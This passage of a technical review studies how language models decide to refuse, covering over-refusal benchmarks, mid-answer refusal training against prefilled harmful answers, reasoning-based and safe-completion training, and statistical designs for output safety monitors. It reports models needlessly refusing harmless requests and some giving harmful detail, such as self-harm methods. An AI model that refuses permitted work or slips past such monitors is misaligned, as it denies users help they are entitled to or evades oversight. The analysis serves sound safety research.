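Half of Llama-3-8B's needless refusals on these tests disappeared without new information or training, so the model must already have had enough information to avoid them. The safety result is less informative because the models refused over 99% of the malicious requests even before the change. Those requests were too easy to show how the method handles harmful requests that a model finds hard to classify. After the change, Gemma-2-9B still refused 62.6% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, down from 78.7%.

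### Letting a refusal begin mid-answer

A model that can refuse only at the start of an answer has to be cautious there. If it could also stop later, it might safely begin answering more borderline requests. Qi and colleagues proposed training models to do this with examples in which a harmful answer has begun and the correct continuation is a refusal. Decoupled Refusal Training, which Tian and colleagues discuss, similarly teaches a model to switch to refusing at different points in an answer.

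Lyu and colleagues tested Qi and colleagues' method on Llama-2-7B-Chat by having the model continue answers that had already turned harmful. After ordinary refusal training, the model continued the harmful answer in 75% of cases when it already contained 25 harmful tokens, and in 84% when it contained 100. After training with Qi and colleagues' method, those rates fell to 4% and 21%.

The model recovered less reliably when the harmful passage came later in the answer than it had in training, failing between 18% and 34% of the time, depending on the length of the passage. Lyu and colleagues reduced this failure rate to between 3% and 6% by considering 32 positions for each training example and using the one where the model was most likely to continue.

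These experiments counted only harmful answers, so they don't show how the training affects responses to harmless requests. It could help, because the model no longer needs to refuse at the first sign of risk, or hurt, because the model has more chances to refuse by mistake. In the earlier comparison by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, training Llama-3-8B to refuse after a few words modestly reduced its needless refusals.

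A late refusal also leaves the earlier text on the user's screen, unless the system can backtrack and remove it. Methods that prompt the model to reconsider at intervals, such as *Any-Depth Alignment*, have the same limitation.

### Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model can write hundreds of words about a request before the user sees a reply, so it no longer has to decide whether to refuse in the first words of that reply. For example, OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to recall the relevant parts of a written safety policy in its reasoning and apply them before it replies.

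Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built training data for a similar purpose. One language model wrote harmless requests that looked dangerous, another tried to judge whether each was unsafe, and a request was kept only if at least one of a pool of models refused it. The answers in the resulting 15,000 training examples first distinguish the safe and unsafe readings of a request, then help with the safe one and explain the concern about the unsafe one. One version of the data puts this structure in the visible answer, and a second adds a long reasoning passage before the answer.

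Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on about 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. Without their reasoning passages, the FalseReject examples raised Llama-3-8B's score on harmless prompts from the hard subset of OR-Bench from 44.6% to 64.7%. Its safety scores stayed the same or rose slightly. Models trained on general reasoning examples refused too few harmful prompts. Llama-3-8B scored 98.3% on the harmless prompts but only 17.1% on one set of harmful ones. Adding FalseReject's reasoning examples raised both scores to 100% and barely changed its scores on two tests of general ability.

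Zhang and colleagues count a safe partial answer as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts. A model that gave every request a cautious partial answer would therefore score 100% on both, and FalseReject trains models to give answers much like that. The perfect scores show that the models stopped flatly refusing harmless requests and stopped providing harmful content, but not that they learned to tell the two kinds of request apart.

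The training affected more than the opening words. Zhang and colleagues compared three fine-tuned models with their base versions, token by token, on 1,000 refusals. After the first five tokens, the fine-tuned models differed more from the base models in their predictions than the developers' own chat versions did. This fits the account of autoregressive consistency, since a base model can complete a stock apology more easily than it can predict an argument about two readings of a request.

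Reasoning alone doesn't prevent over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models from 2025 and earlier on 1,100 harmless prompts, DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 87.5%, the highest share of any model. Two other reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, did worse than the average non-reasoning model.

### Whether a reasoned decision is still one-shot

Moving the decision into the reasoning can recreate the problem, because the reasoning also has first words. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *First Token Matters* that two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 nearly always began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. On harmful prompts, the internal activity associated with refusal dropped sharply at that first token.

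They then changed how the reasoning began. One version inserted the sentence "Let's think about safety first." The other inserted a single artificial token whose internal representation they had trained on 1,000 examples. The harmless prompts in the table are from XSTest.

| Model | Added opening | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
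| R1-8B | Safety sentence | 37.3% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 22.4% |
| R1-8B | Trained token | 37.3% → 2.2% | 5.2% → 11.6% |
| R1-7B | Safety sentence | 49.2% → 24.6% | 13.2% → 38.0% |
| R1-7B | Trained token | 49.2% → 4.8% | 13.2% → 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Safety sentence | 5.8% → 0.3% | 1.6% → 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained token | 5.8% → 0.0% | 1.6% → 11.2% |

In R1-7B, the safety sentence reduced harmful answers by about 25 percentage points but increased needless refusals by about the same amount, so Youden's J stayed near 0.38. In R1-8B, the trained token improved J from about 0.58 to 0.86. In Qwen3-8B, which was already fairly safe, the same technique lowered J slightly, from 0.93 to 0.89. A few words at the start of the reasoning can therefore still change how willing a model is to answer, even though it has plenty of room to reconsider.

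Training a model to begin with the safety sentence had an even larger effect than inserting it each time. Yang and colleagues found that after this training, R1-8B refused 74.8% of XSTest's safe prompts.

Even perfect reasoning can't reveal the user's purpose, because the model writes its reasoning from the same prompt as its answer, with no evidence from outside the conversation. Reasoning can bring the model closer to the best ROC curve that the prompt allows, but not past it.

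Reasoning can help more with the other unknown, the content of the answer. If the model drafts an answer in its reasoning and checks the draft, as in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, it can base its decision on what it is about to write, though the decision is still final once the visible answer begins. If the model uses its reasoning only to classify the request, as o3 did with the blunter fireworks question, it does more computation on the same prompt but still has no draft showing what a careful answer would contain.

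## Offering partial answers instead of a yes or a no

A system that can only answer in full or refuse has no good option when a request is probably honest but a full answer could help a malicious user do serious damage. Many such requests have a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. If the system can give that answer, its decision is no longer binary, but it can still be made early and never revised. Comparing systems with and without this option therefore helps show how much of the bad trade-off comes from the binary choice alone.

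### What a third option is worth

Suppose a full answer is worth 1 unit to an honest user and does 20 units of damage if the user misuses it. A partial answer is worth 0.6 and does 1 unit of damage, and a refusal is worth 0. The numbers are only illustrative. If $p$ is the chance of misuse, the expected values are

$$\text{full: } (1-p) - 20p = 1 - 21p \qquad \text{partial: } 0.6(1-p) - p = 0.6 - 1.6p$$

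A full answer is better than a refusal when $p$ is below 1/21, or 4.8%, the same cut-off the cost rule gave earlier for a binary gate. A partial answer is better than a full one when $p$ is above about 2%, and better than a refusal when $p$ is below 37.5%. The table gives the total value for 100 requests.

| Chance of misuse | Full answers | Partial answers | Refusals | Best binary choice | Best of the three |
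|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 | 58 | 0 | Full | Full |
| 4% | 16 | 54 | 0 | Full | Partial |
| 5% | −5 | 52 | 0 | Refuse | Partial |
| 20% | −320 | 28 | 0 | Refuse | Partial |
| 40% | −740 | −4 | 0 | Refuse | Refuse |

The 5% row is the earlier example of a hundred people who send the same sentence, five of whom mean harm. A gate that could identify those five would answer the other 95 people in full, for a value of 95. A binary gate that can't identify them refuses everyone and gets 0. Partial answers get 52, which recovers more than half of the lost value without better evidence about who means harm. Recovering the remaining 43 units depends on finding out who is asking.

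Partial answers can also make a system more careful. At a 4% chance of misuse, the binary gate answers everyone in full and causes 80 units of damage per 100 requests, while partial answers cause 4 units.

This works only if the partial answer keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the damage. Here it keeps 60% of the benefit and 5% of the damage. If it also kept 60% of the damage, or 12 of the 20 units, it would never be the best choice, whatever the chance of misuse.

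Refusing can still be right when the stakes are high enough. In the earlier pathogen example, misuse of a full answer was 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. Even if a partial answer did only a tenth of that damage, the gate should refuse any request with more than a 0.06% chance of misuse, and the average request on that topic has a 0.1% chance.

There is some evidence that users value partial answers about as much as the example assumes. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings of chatbot replies from 480 people. Partial answers scored lower than full answers on measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction, but the drop was less than half as large as for flat refusals. On a scale where a refusal scores 0 and a full answer scores 1, partial answers would therefore score above 0.5.

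These ratings measure how people felt while playing an assigned role and don't show whether they could have finished a real task. The partial answers were also deliberately vague and never said that they left anything out. Some people may have liked them because they didn't notice that anything was missing, and a user who mistakes a vague answer for a complete one could come to harm.

### How safe-completion training works

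OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Like deliberative alignment, on which it builds, it has two stages.

In the first stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. It has to choose one of three responses:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives high-level guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the topic but doesn't forbid it
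- a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives, if the model can't safely help even in part

A judge model removes unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answers when given the prompt but not the policy.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each response $i$, one scoring model rates safety $s_i$ and another rates helpfulness $h_i$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

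$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

A detailed but clearly forbidden answer might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal is perfectly safe, but its reward is also close to 0 because it is barely helpful. A safe partial answer with $h = 0.6$ gets 0.6. If the two scores were added instead of multiplied, the forbidden answer and the refusal would each get about 1 out of 2.

The helpfulness score also rewards indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer way to reach the user's goal. Ordinary scoring models might instead discourage such answers. Zheng and colleagues found that the models they tested often ranked partial answers below every kind of refusal, although users preferred the partial answers.

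Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer, so the model gets no reward for labelling the request correctly. Yuan and colleagues describe a matching change in OpenAI's policy on illegal activity. The test used to be whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but nothing that would help someone steal a particular car. The user's purpose still counts if stated, so the model refuses to give even general information to someone who announces a plan to blow up a building.

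Under the new policy, OpenAI therefore sets a level of detail that it is willing to give anyone who might plausibly be asking, instead of trying to work out the hidden purpose of a dual-use request.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the change with the fireworks question, which o3 answered in full when it was phrased neutrally and refused when it was phrased more bluntly. GPT-5 declined to give specific figures for the neutral version, but it referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft questions for suppliers. An honest fireworks technician gets less help from this reply than from o3's. Here, as in the 4% row of the table, the partial answer replaced a full answer rather than a refusal. OpenAI shows GPT-5's reply only to the neutral phrasing, so we can't tell from this example whether both versions now get the same treatment.

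### What OpenAI's tests found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each prompt. The controlled pair had the same architecture and training data apart from the safety training, which taught one model to refuse and the other to use safe completions. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways.

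An automatic grader marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. In the production pair, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

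Helpfulness rose everywhere, but unevenly. In the controlled pair, the gains were small on harmless and dual-use prompts but more than a full point on malicious ones. A flat refusal scores 1 on this scale, safety advice scores 2, and useful alternatives score 3, so much of the improvement may come from better refusals rather than fewer refusals of honest people. Some honest users probably did benefit, since OpenAI's classifier tended to label arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. A later method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), aims only to improve refusals. It keeps the refusal boundary and adds explanations and alternatives.

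Human reviewers who were not given OpenAI's policy also compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five people judged each pair.

| Pair | Answers rated safe, refusal training | Answers rated safe, safe completion | Judged more helpful, refusal training | Judged more helpful, safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Production | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

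The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the reviewers judged safety by their own standards. The automatic grader, by contrast, scored answers on much the same qualities that the training had rewarded, which could have favoured the new method.

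The safe-completion models' mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on the same prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful, so GPT-5's better safety on this topic may be partly due to its other differences from o3.

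In the controlled pair, however, safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, a category that made up two-thirds of all the prompts. Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably mild, which would fit the pattern in their severity ratings. Outside evidence matters because OpenAI designed the method, ran the tests and chose what to publish.

### Outside tests of GPT-5 and later models

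The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers 63 times and GPT-4o 52 times. The group blamed safe completion, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025).

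The test can't establish that, because the two models differ in far more than their safety training, and chance could explain a gap of 11 answers in 120. But one example reported by Futurism points to a weakness. When the researchers asked for common methods of self-harm, GPT-4o told the user to get help, while GPT-5 listed six. On a topic like this, a general overview can be harmful even without operational detail. OpenAI says an update on October 3, 2025, cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

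Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on health questions in *Health-ORSC-Bench*, giving 30 models 31,920 supposedly harmless prompts. To make the prompts, they had the open model Kimi-K2 rewrite 2,306 harmful health requests and kept the rewrites that at least four of seven guard models classified as harmless. A hard subset contains the about 1,000 prompts that ten or more of the tested models refused.

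GPT-5 refused 66.8% of the hard subset, compared with 60.3% for the refusal-trained o4-mini and 50.1% for Claude Opus 4.1. Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1%, but it also refused fewer openly harmful prompts. At face value, safe-completion training hadn't made GPT-5 less likely to refuse.

That reading is doubtful because the benchmark detects refusals by matching keywords. GPT-5's reply about fireworks began with an apology and "I can't help" before it offered guidance, so a keyword matcher would probably count it as a flat refusal. When a judge model counted partial and full answers to the same prompts, GPT-5 had a high rate of safe completions. The refusal rate and the safe completion rate can both be high only if many answers were counted as both. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that take images as well as text, avoids this problem by removing safe completions from the refusal count.

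Some of the prompts may not be harmless either. The original prompts were harmful, and the researchers told Kimi-K2 to rewrite them without language that might set off a moderation system but to "retain the original prompt intention". One rewrite reads like a request to fake medical evidence. It asks for a way to present the colours in images of a skin lesion so that they support an "illusory" story. Fifteen models refused it, and the benchmark counts those refusals as errors. Health-ORSC-Bench is therefore stronger evidence that models differ widely in how often they refuse than it is that GPT-5 refuses two-thirds of difficult but legitimate health questions.

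*RefusalBench* counts partial answers separately from refusals in its biology results, which show that OpenAI doesn't use partial answers everywhere. On prompts about the most dangerous proteins, GPT-5.5 refused outright 87.2% of the time and gave a partial answer 6.8% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 6.4% of the time and gave a partial answer 64.3% of the time. Refusal rates alone don't show how much more permissive Qwen3 Next was than Gemini. Qwen3 Next refused 6.8% of these prompts, about the same as Gemini, but answered 72.8% in full, compared with Gemini's 16.2%.

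### When a partial answer is still unsafe

The most direct outside test of safe completion is *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026). It uses 115 sets of prompts, each built around one task, with a harmless version, a malicious version and five phrasings of a dual-use version. The paper tested 20 models and scored each answer by multiplying safety by helpfulness, much as OpenAI's reward does, so an unsafe answer scores 0.

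GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, came first, averaging 0.63 on dual-use prompts, compared with 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.48 across all the models. This supports OpenAI's claims, though GPT-5.4 also generated the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, including its own. On dual-use prompts, its harm ratings differed from human ones by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, so small differences between models mean little.

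Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by type. Outright refusals were very rare.

| Type of answer | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |
| High-level answer on the same topic | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 19% |

High-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. Changing the task worked much better. If someone asks how scam emails get past a company's filters, for example, a model could explain in detail how to test and strengthen those filters.

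The comparison may be unfair to high-level answers, because models probably use them for riskier prompts and answer directly when a request looks mild. The figures also count every unsafe answer equally, whether it is a vague hint or a full set of instructions. Still, they cast doubt on the assumption that a general answer does only a twentieth of the damage of a detailed one. A developer who wants the benefit in the payoff example has to measure the harm partial answers do and can't infer it from their lack of detail.

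Wording still matters. On average, models answered all five phrasings safely for 53% of dual-use requests and all five unsafely for 21%. For 25%, the outcome depended on the phrasing. GPT-5.4's score varied by an average of 0.27 between the best and worst phrasing of the same request, but by only 0.08 among its safe answers. So phrasing had little effect on how much its safe answers helped, but could still lead it to answer unsafely. Safe-completion training hasn't removed the kind of inconsistency that o3 showed with the fireworks question.

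### Separating the binary choice from timing

OpenAI's controlled comparison of two models is the best evidence that part of the bad trade-off comes from the binary choice rather than the timing of the decision. Human reviewers found the model trained on safe completions more helpful and slightly safer than the other. The experiment added no repeated checks to either model, so later or repeated checks can't explain the gain.

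It is harder to say how much the option of giving partial answers contributed, because the training changed two things at once. It let the model give partial answers, and it gave feedback on which content breaks the policy, whereas refusal training rewards the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. That feedback could have improved the model's judgement even if the model still had to either answer fully or refuse. Training a third model with the new reward but without partial answers would separate the two effects.

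Partial answers also allow a new kind of failure, in which the model chooses the right response but then writes too much. Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked whether the right response was a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models mostly chose a full answer, so they hadn't recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had given unsafe detail.

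Asking the models directly may have made them more cautious than they are in ordinary use. But where a model recognised the risk and still wrote unsafe detail, a better decision at the start wouldn't have helped, because catching that mistake requires checking the answer itself.

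## Spreading the decision over the answer

Repeated gating means deciding again at intervals whether to refuse while the model writes its answer. Each new passage, such as a sentence or two, can supply evidence that the prompt lacked. Statisticians have studied decisions of this kind since the 1940s, and their results help predict when later checks will reduce needless refusals or add to them.

### How evidence adds up

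Suppose the prompt's score separates harmful requests from harmless ones by 2 standard deviations, as in the weakest gate considered earlier. Each passage of the answer then adds a score with a separation of 1. If the scores are independent, the best way to combine them is a weighted sum, and after $n$ passages its separation is

$$d = \sqrt{2^2 + n \cdot 1^2} = \sqrt{4 + n}$$

After five passages, the separation reaches 3, and the false alarm rate at 95% detection falls from 36% to 8.8%, according to the earlier table. After twelve, the separation reaches 4 and the rate falls to 0.9%.

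Independence means that, among harmless answers and among harmful ones, a high score on one passage doesn't make a high score on the next more likely. Real passages probably aren't independent, because they share a topic and a style. If every pair of passage scores has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ passages add only $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ under the square root. With $\rho = 0.5$ that amount never exceeds 2, so however long the answer gets, the separation stays below 2.45 and the false alarm rate above 21%.

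When the harm depends only on the user's purpose, which the answer can't reveal, passages add nothing and the separation remains at 2.

### Why a later check needs a more lenient first gate

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, worked out when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every possible decision. A sufficient condition is that someone could reproduce the second source from the first without knowing the truth. A prompt with part of its answer meets this condition relative to the prompt alone, since anyone can discard the answer. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when there are only two possibilities, such as harmful and harmless, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. The best ROC curve for the prompt and partial answer together is therefore never below the best one for the prompt alone.

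This guarantee assumes that the evidence is free and that the decision-maker chooses the best action given that evidence. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) prove in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* that more informative data can do harm when the decision-maker follows a fixed rule instead.

More evidence can increase the total loss if the gate's threshold is badly set. With the earlier losses of 1 unit for a false alarm and 20 for a miss, the best cut-off is a 4.8% chance of harm, but suppose the operator blocks anything above 1%. Two thousand requests arrive, each with a 0.9% chance of harm. The gate lets them all through, and the 18 harmful ones produce a loss of 360 units. If the first passage of each answer instead splits the requests into 1,000 with a 0.3% chance of harm and 1,000 with a 1.5% chance, the gate blocks the second group, which contains 985 harmless requests.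 It still lets through 3 harmful requests from the first group, so the total loss rises to 1,045. The new evidence was accurate, but a 1.5% chance of harm is still too low to justify blocking.

A monitor behind an unchanged upfront gate can add refusals but not remove any. The system refuses every harmless request that the gate refuses, plus any others whose answers the monitor stops. Even a perfect monitor can't reverse the gate's refusals, because the model never writes answers to those requests for it to check. To refuse fewer harmless requests than the gate does now, the system needs a more lenient gate and must rely on the monitor to catch the additional harmful requests that get through.

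The table shows how much this helps when the prompt has a separation of 2 and the monitor decides after twelve independent passages. The monitor's threshold gives a 2% false alarm rate. The strict gate catches 95% of harmful prompts, and the lenient gate refuses 1% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests stopped before any text |
|---|---|---|---|
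| Strict gate alone | 36.1% | 95% | 95% |
| Strict gate and monitor | 37.4% | 99.6% | 95% |
| Lenient gate and monitor | 3.0% | 95% | 37% |
| Monitor alone | 2.0% | 92% | 0% |

The lenient gate and the monitor together stop as many harmful requests as the strict gate did and refuse about a twelfth as many harmless ones. A monitor that combined the prompt's score with the passage scores could reduce false alarms further, to 0.9%. Since the chat model's own refusals also belong to $A$, a developer may have to retrain the model as well as relax the filter.

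The last column of the table shows the drawback. With the lenient gate, 58% of harmful requests get twelve passages of an answer before the monitor stops it. This matters a great deal if the user reads the answer as it is generated, but little if the operator holds the text back until the check is finished.

### Wald's test

A monitor that always waits for twelve passages wastes time on clear cases. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each passage it updates a running total,

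$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(s_i \mid \text{harmful})}{P(s_i \mid \text{harmless})}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of passage $i$. For a target false alarm rate $\alpha$ and miss rate $\beta$, the test blocks the answer when the total reaches $\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ and clears it when the total falls to $\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$. Between these limits it reads another passage.

With a false alarm rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 5%, the limits are 5.25 and −2.99. If the separation is 1, a passage with score $s$ adds $s - 0.5$ to the total. On average, harmful passages add 0.5 and harmless ones subtract 0.5, so it should take roughly ten harmful passages to reach the upper limit and six harmless ones to reach the lower.

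Wald's test needs an average of 9.7 passages for harmful answers and 5.9 for harmless ones, according to formulas in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026). The formulas are approximate here because they treat evidence as arriving continuously, not in whole passages. A fixed-length test needs 17.8 passages for the same error rates, or 18 in practice, so Wald's test saves 46% of the reading on harmful answers and 67% on harmless ones. Doerks and colleagues prove that the saving is always between 36% and 75% when the two error rates are equal. When the rates are unequal and both very small, the saving on the slower of the two cases can almost disappear.

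Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether the answer is harmful or harmless. Individual answers can still take much longer than the average. If an answer's passages score halfway between typical harmless and harmful ones, the total drifts in neither direction, and the test takes about 16 passages.

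The prompt can count as the first observation. At a separation of 2, it carries as much evidence as four passages.

Adding the logarithms is correct only if the passages are independent. Otherwise the total includes the same evidence more than once. In the extreme case, every passage repeats the first one's score, and any answer with a first score above 0.5 eventually reaches the upper limit. That would happen to 31% of harmless answers, rather than the 0.5% the operator had planned for.

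### Answers that turn harmful partway

Wald's test also assumes that an answer is harmful from start to finish or not at all. But an answer about a poison might begin with several paragraphs of history, and six harmless passages are usually enough for the test to clear it. Removing the lower limit doesn't fix this, because twelve harmless passages would take the total down to about −6, and the monitor would then need about 22 harmful passages to raise it to 5.25.

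In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page solved this problem for factory inspection with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which never falls below zero:

$$C_n = \max\left(0,\; C_{n-1} + \log \frac{P(s_n \mid \text{harmful})}{P(s_n \mid \text{harmless})}\right)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $C_n$ reaches a limit $h$. Harmless passages can no longer build up a negative total that later harm must first cancel. With $h = 5$ and a separation of 1, the alarm comes on average about ten passages after the harm begins, and a false alarm occurs about once in 940 harmless passages.

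A simpler monitor judges each passage by itself. *SPC slides 7*, a set of lecture notes on quality control, explains that this approach works for large, abrupt changes but is slow to detect small, persistent ones. If both monitors raise false alarms equally often, the simpler one takes an average of 52 passages to detect harm with a separation of 1, while CUSUM takes 10. For blatant harm with a separation of 4, the simpler monitor takes 1.2 passages and the same CUSUM takes 2. A monitor may therefore need no memory to detect complete recipes, but it does need memory to detect instructions that emerge gradually.

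The longer a harmless answer is, the more likely CUSUM is to raise a false alarm. At $h = 5$, the monitor would stop about 2% of harmless answers with 20 passages and nearly 20% of those with 200. Raising $h$ to about 6.4 reduces the rate for 20 passages to about 0.5%, but increases the average delay to 13 passages.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

The main objection to repeated gating is that every check is another chance to refuse by mistake. Twenty independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, stop

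$$1 - 0.995^{20} = 9.5\%$$

of harmless answers. An operator who tests the monitor on single passages could easily miss this.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that in one scenario, ten unadjusted looks at the growing data raised a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Ten independent tests would have raised it to 40%. The repeated looks raised it less because each one reused data from the earlier ones.

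For the same reason, dividing the error rate by the number of looks is stricter than necessary. In McPherson's scenario, that would have allowed 0.5% per look, but 1.07% per look was strict enough to bring the overall error rate back to 5%. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* states more generally that standard corrections for multiple tests are too conservative for accumulating data. A monitor that rereads the whole answer at each check is like a trial with accumulating data, while one that reads only the newest passage is closer to running independent tests.

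E-processes avoid the need to count the checks. An e-process is a running measure of evidence $E_t$ that starts at 1 and is never negative. If the answer is harmless, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 at whatever point the monitor stops. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain such measures as a gambler's wealth. Here the gambler bets that the answer is harmful, and if it is harmless, the bets don't make money on average. The likelihood ratio of all the scores so far is an e-process, because its average over harmless answers is 1.

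Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in the answer:

$$P(E_t \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

For $\alpha = 0.5\%$ the threshold is 200. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 unit and quits on reaching 200. The expected final wealth is at most 1, so the chance of reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) applies the same rule to reasoning models, and the guarantee holds however often the monitor checks.

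The next table compares four rules on answers of 20 independent passages, with a separation of 1. Every passage in a harmful answer is harmful. The values in the third row are approximate.

| Rule | Harmless answers stopped | Harmful answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each passage alone, 0.5% false alarms per passage | 9.5% | 69% |
| Judge each passage alone, 0.025% per passage | 0.5% | 12% |
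| Stop when the running likelihood ratio reaches 200 | 0.25% | 89% |
| Add up all the scores and decide once at the end | 0.5% | 97% |

Splitting the error budget among the passages keeps false alarms low but loses most of the detection, because no single passage provides enough evidence on its own. Accumulating evidence across passages keeps false alarms low without losing most of the detection. A single check at the end catches the most, but by then the user may have read the whole answer.

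The threshold of 200 is stricter than necessary because only about 0.25% of harmless answers reach it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes how to use a lower threshold by fixing the maximum answer length in advance. The guarantee may then fail for longer answers, so this method suits a product that limits answer length.

E-processes can also handle passages that depend on one another. The monitor has to calculate the likelihood ratio from the joint probability of all the scores so far, because multiplying separate ratios would again count shared evidence twice. The main practical difficulty is that this joint probability is hard to know exactly.

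### A sequential test against one calibrated threshold

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of this kind to find out early whether an AI agent is heading for a wrong answer. A separate model, the verifier, scores the agent's work after each step. A simple classifier then estimates the chance of failure from all the scores so far, and E-valuator converts this estimate into a likelihood ratio.

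Because the ratio is only an estimate, Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false alarm rate. With a variant of the $1/\alpha$ threshold, the monitor exceeded the permitted rate on two of the three datasets in Sadhuka and colleagues' main comparison. They therefore recommend setting the threshold from data. They run the monitor on tasks the agent completed correctly, record its highest value on each, and choose a threshold that few of these values exceed.

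Under this approach's formula and usual settings, an operator who wanted at most 0.5% false alarms would need about 1,700 harmless answers as examples. With fewer, the monitor would never raise an alarm.

On HotpotQA questions, with false alarms limited to 40%, E-valuator flagged 78% of failures and 31% of successes. A single threshold on the verifier's latest score, set by the same method, flagged 36% of failures and 12% of successes. On mathematics problems, with false alarms limited to 30%, E-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps to flag failures, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. No chat service could refuse 30% or 40% of harmless requests, so these tests don't show which method is better at realistic limits.

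Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that a single threshold could do as well. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's safety score falls below the threshold. They set the threshold on complete, labelled examples, counting a harmless one as a false alarm if its score fell below the threshold at any step, so the calibration allows for repeated checking. One version, CRC, keeps false alarms within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, and a stricter one, UCB, does so with high probability.

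Schirmer and colleagues compared these two with two versions of E-valuator. The "anytime" version uses the threshold $1/\alpha$, and the "PAC" version sets its threshold from data. The mathematics test used solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, of which 90% were correct, and by Mistral-7B, of which 26% were correct. FineHarm contains single answers, and the Anthropic Red Teaming data contain whole conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies.

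| Data | Source of the scores | Detection rate | Earlier alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | A model trained to check mathematical steps | E-valuator-anytime highest at strict limits; UCB and E-valuator-PAC about equal | Single threshold, about halfway through |
| FineHarm | A small model trained on this data to detect harmful tokens | Close to 100%, highest for the single threshold | Single threshold |
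| Anthropic Red Teaming | Llama Guard | Below 80%, highest for E-valuator-PAC | Single threshold |

All the monitors kept false alarms within the limit on the two harm datasets. On mathematics, E-valuator-anytime exceeded limits of 5% and 10% with Mistral-7B, which makes its lead in detection less meaningful.

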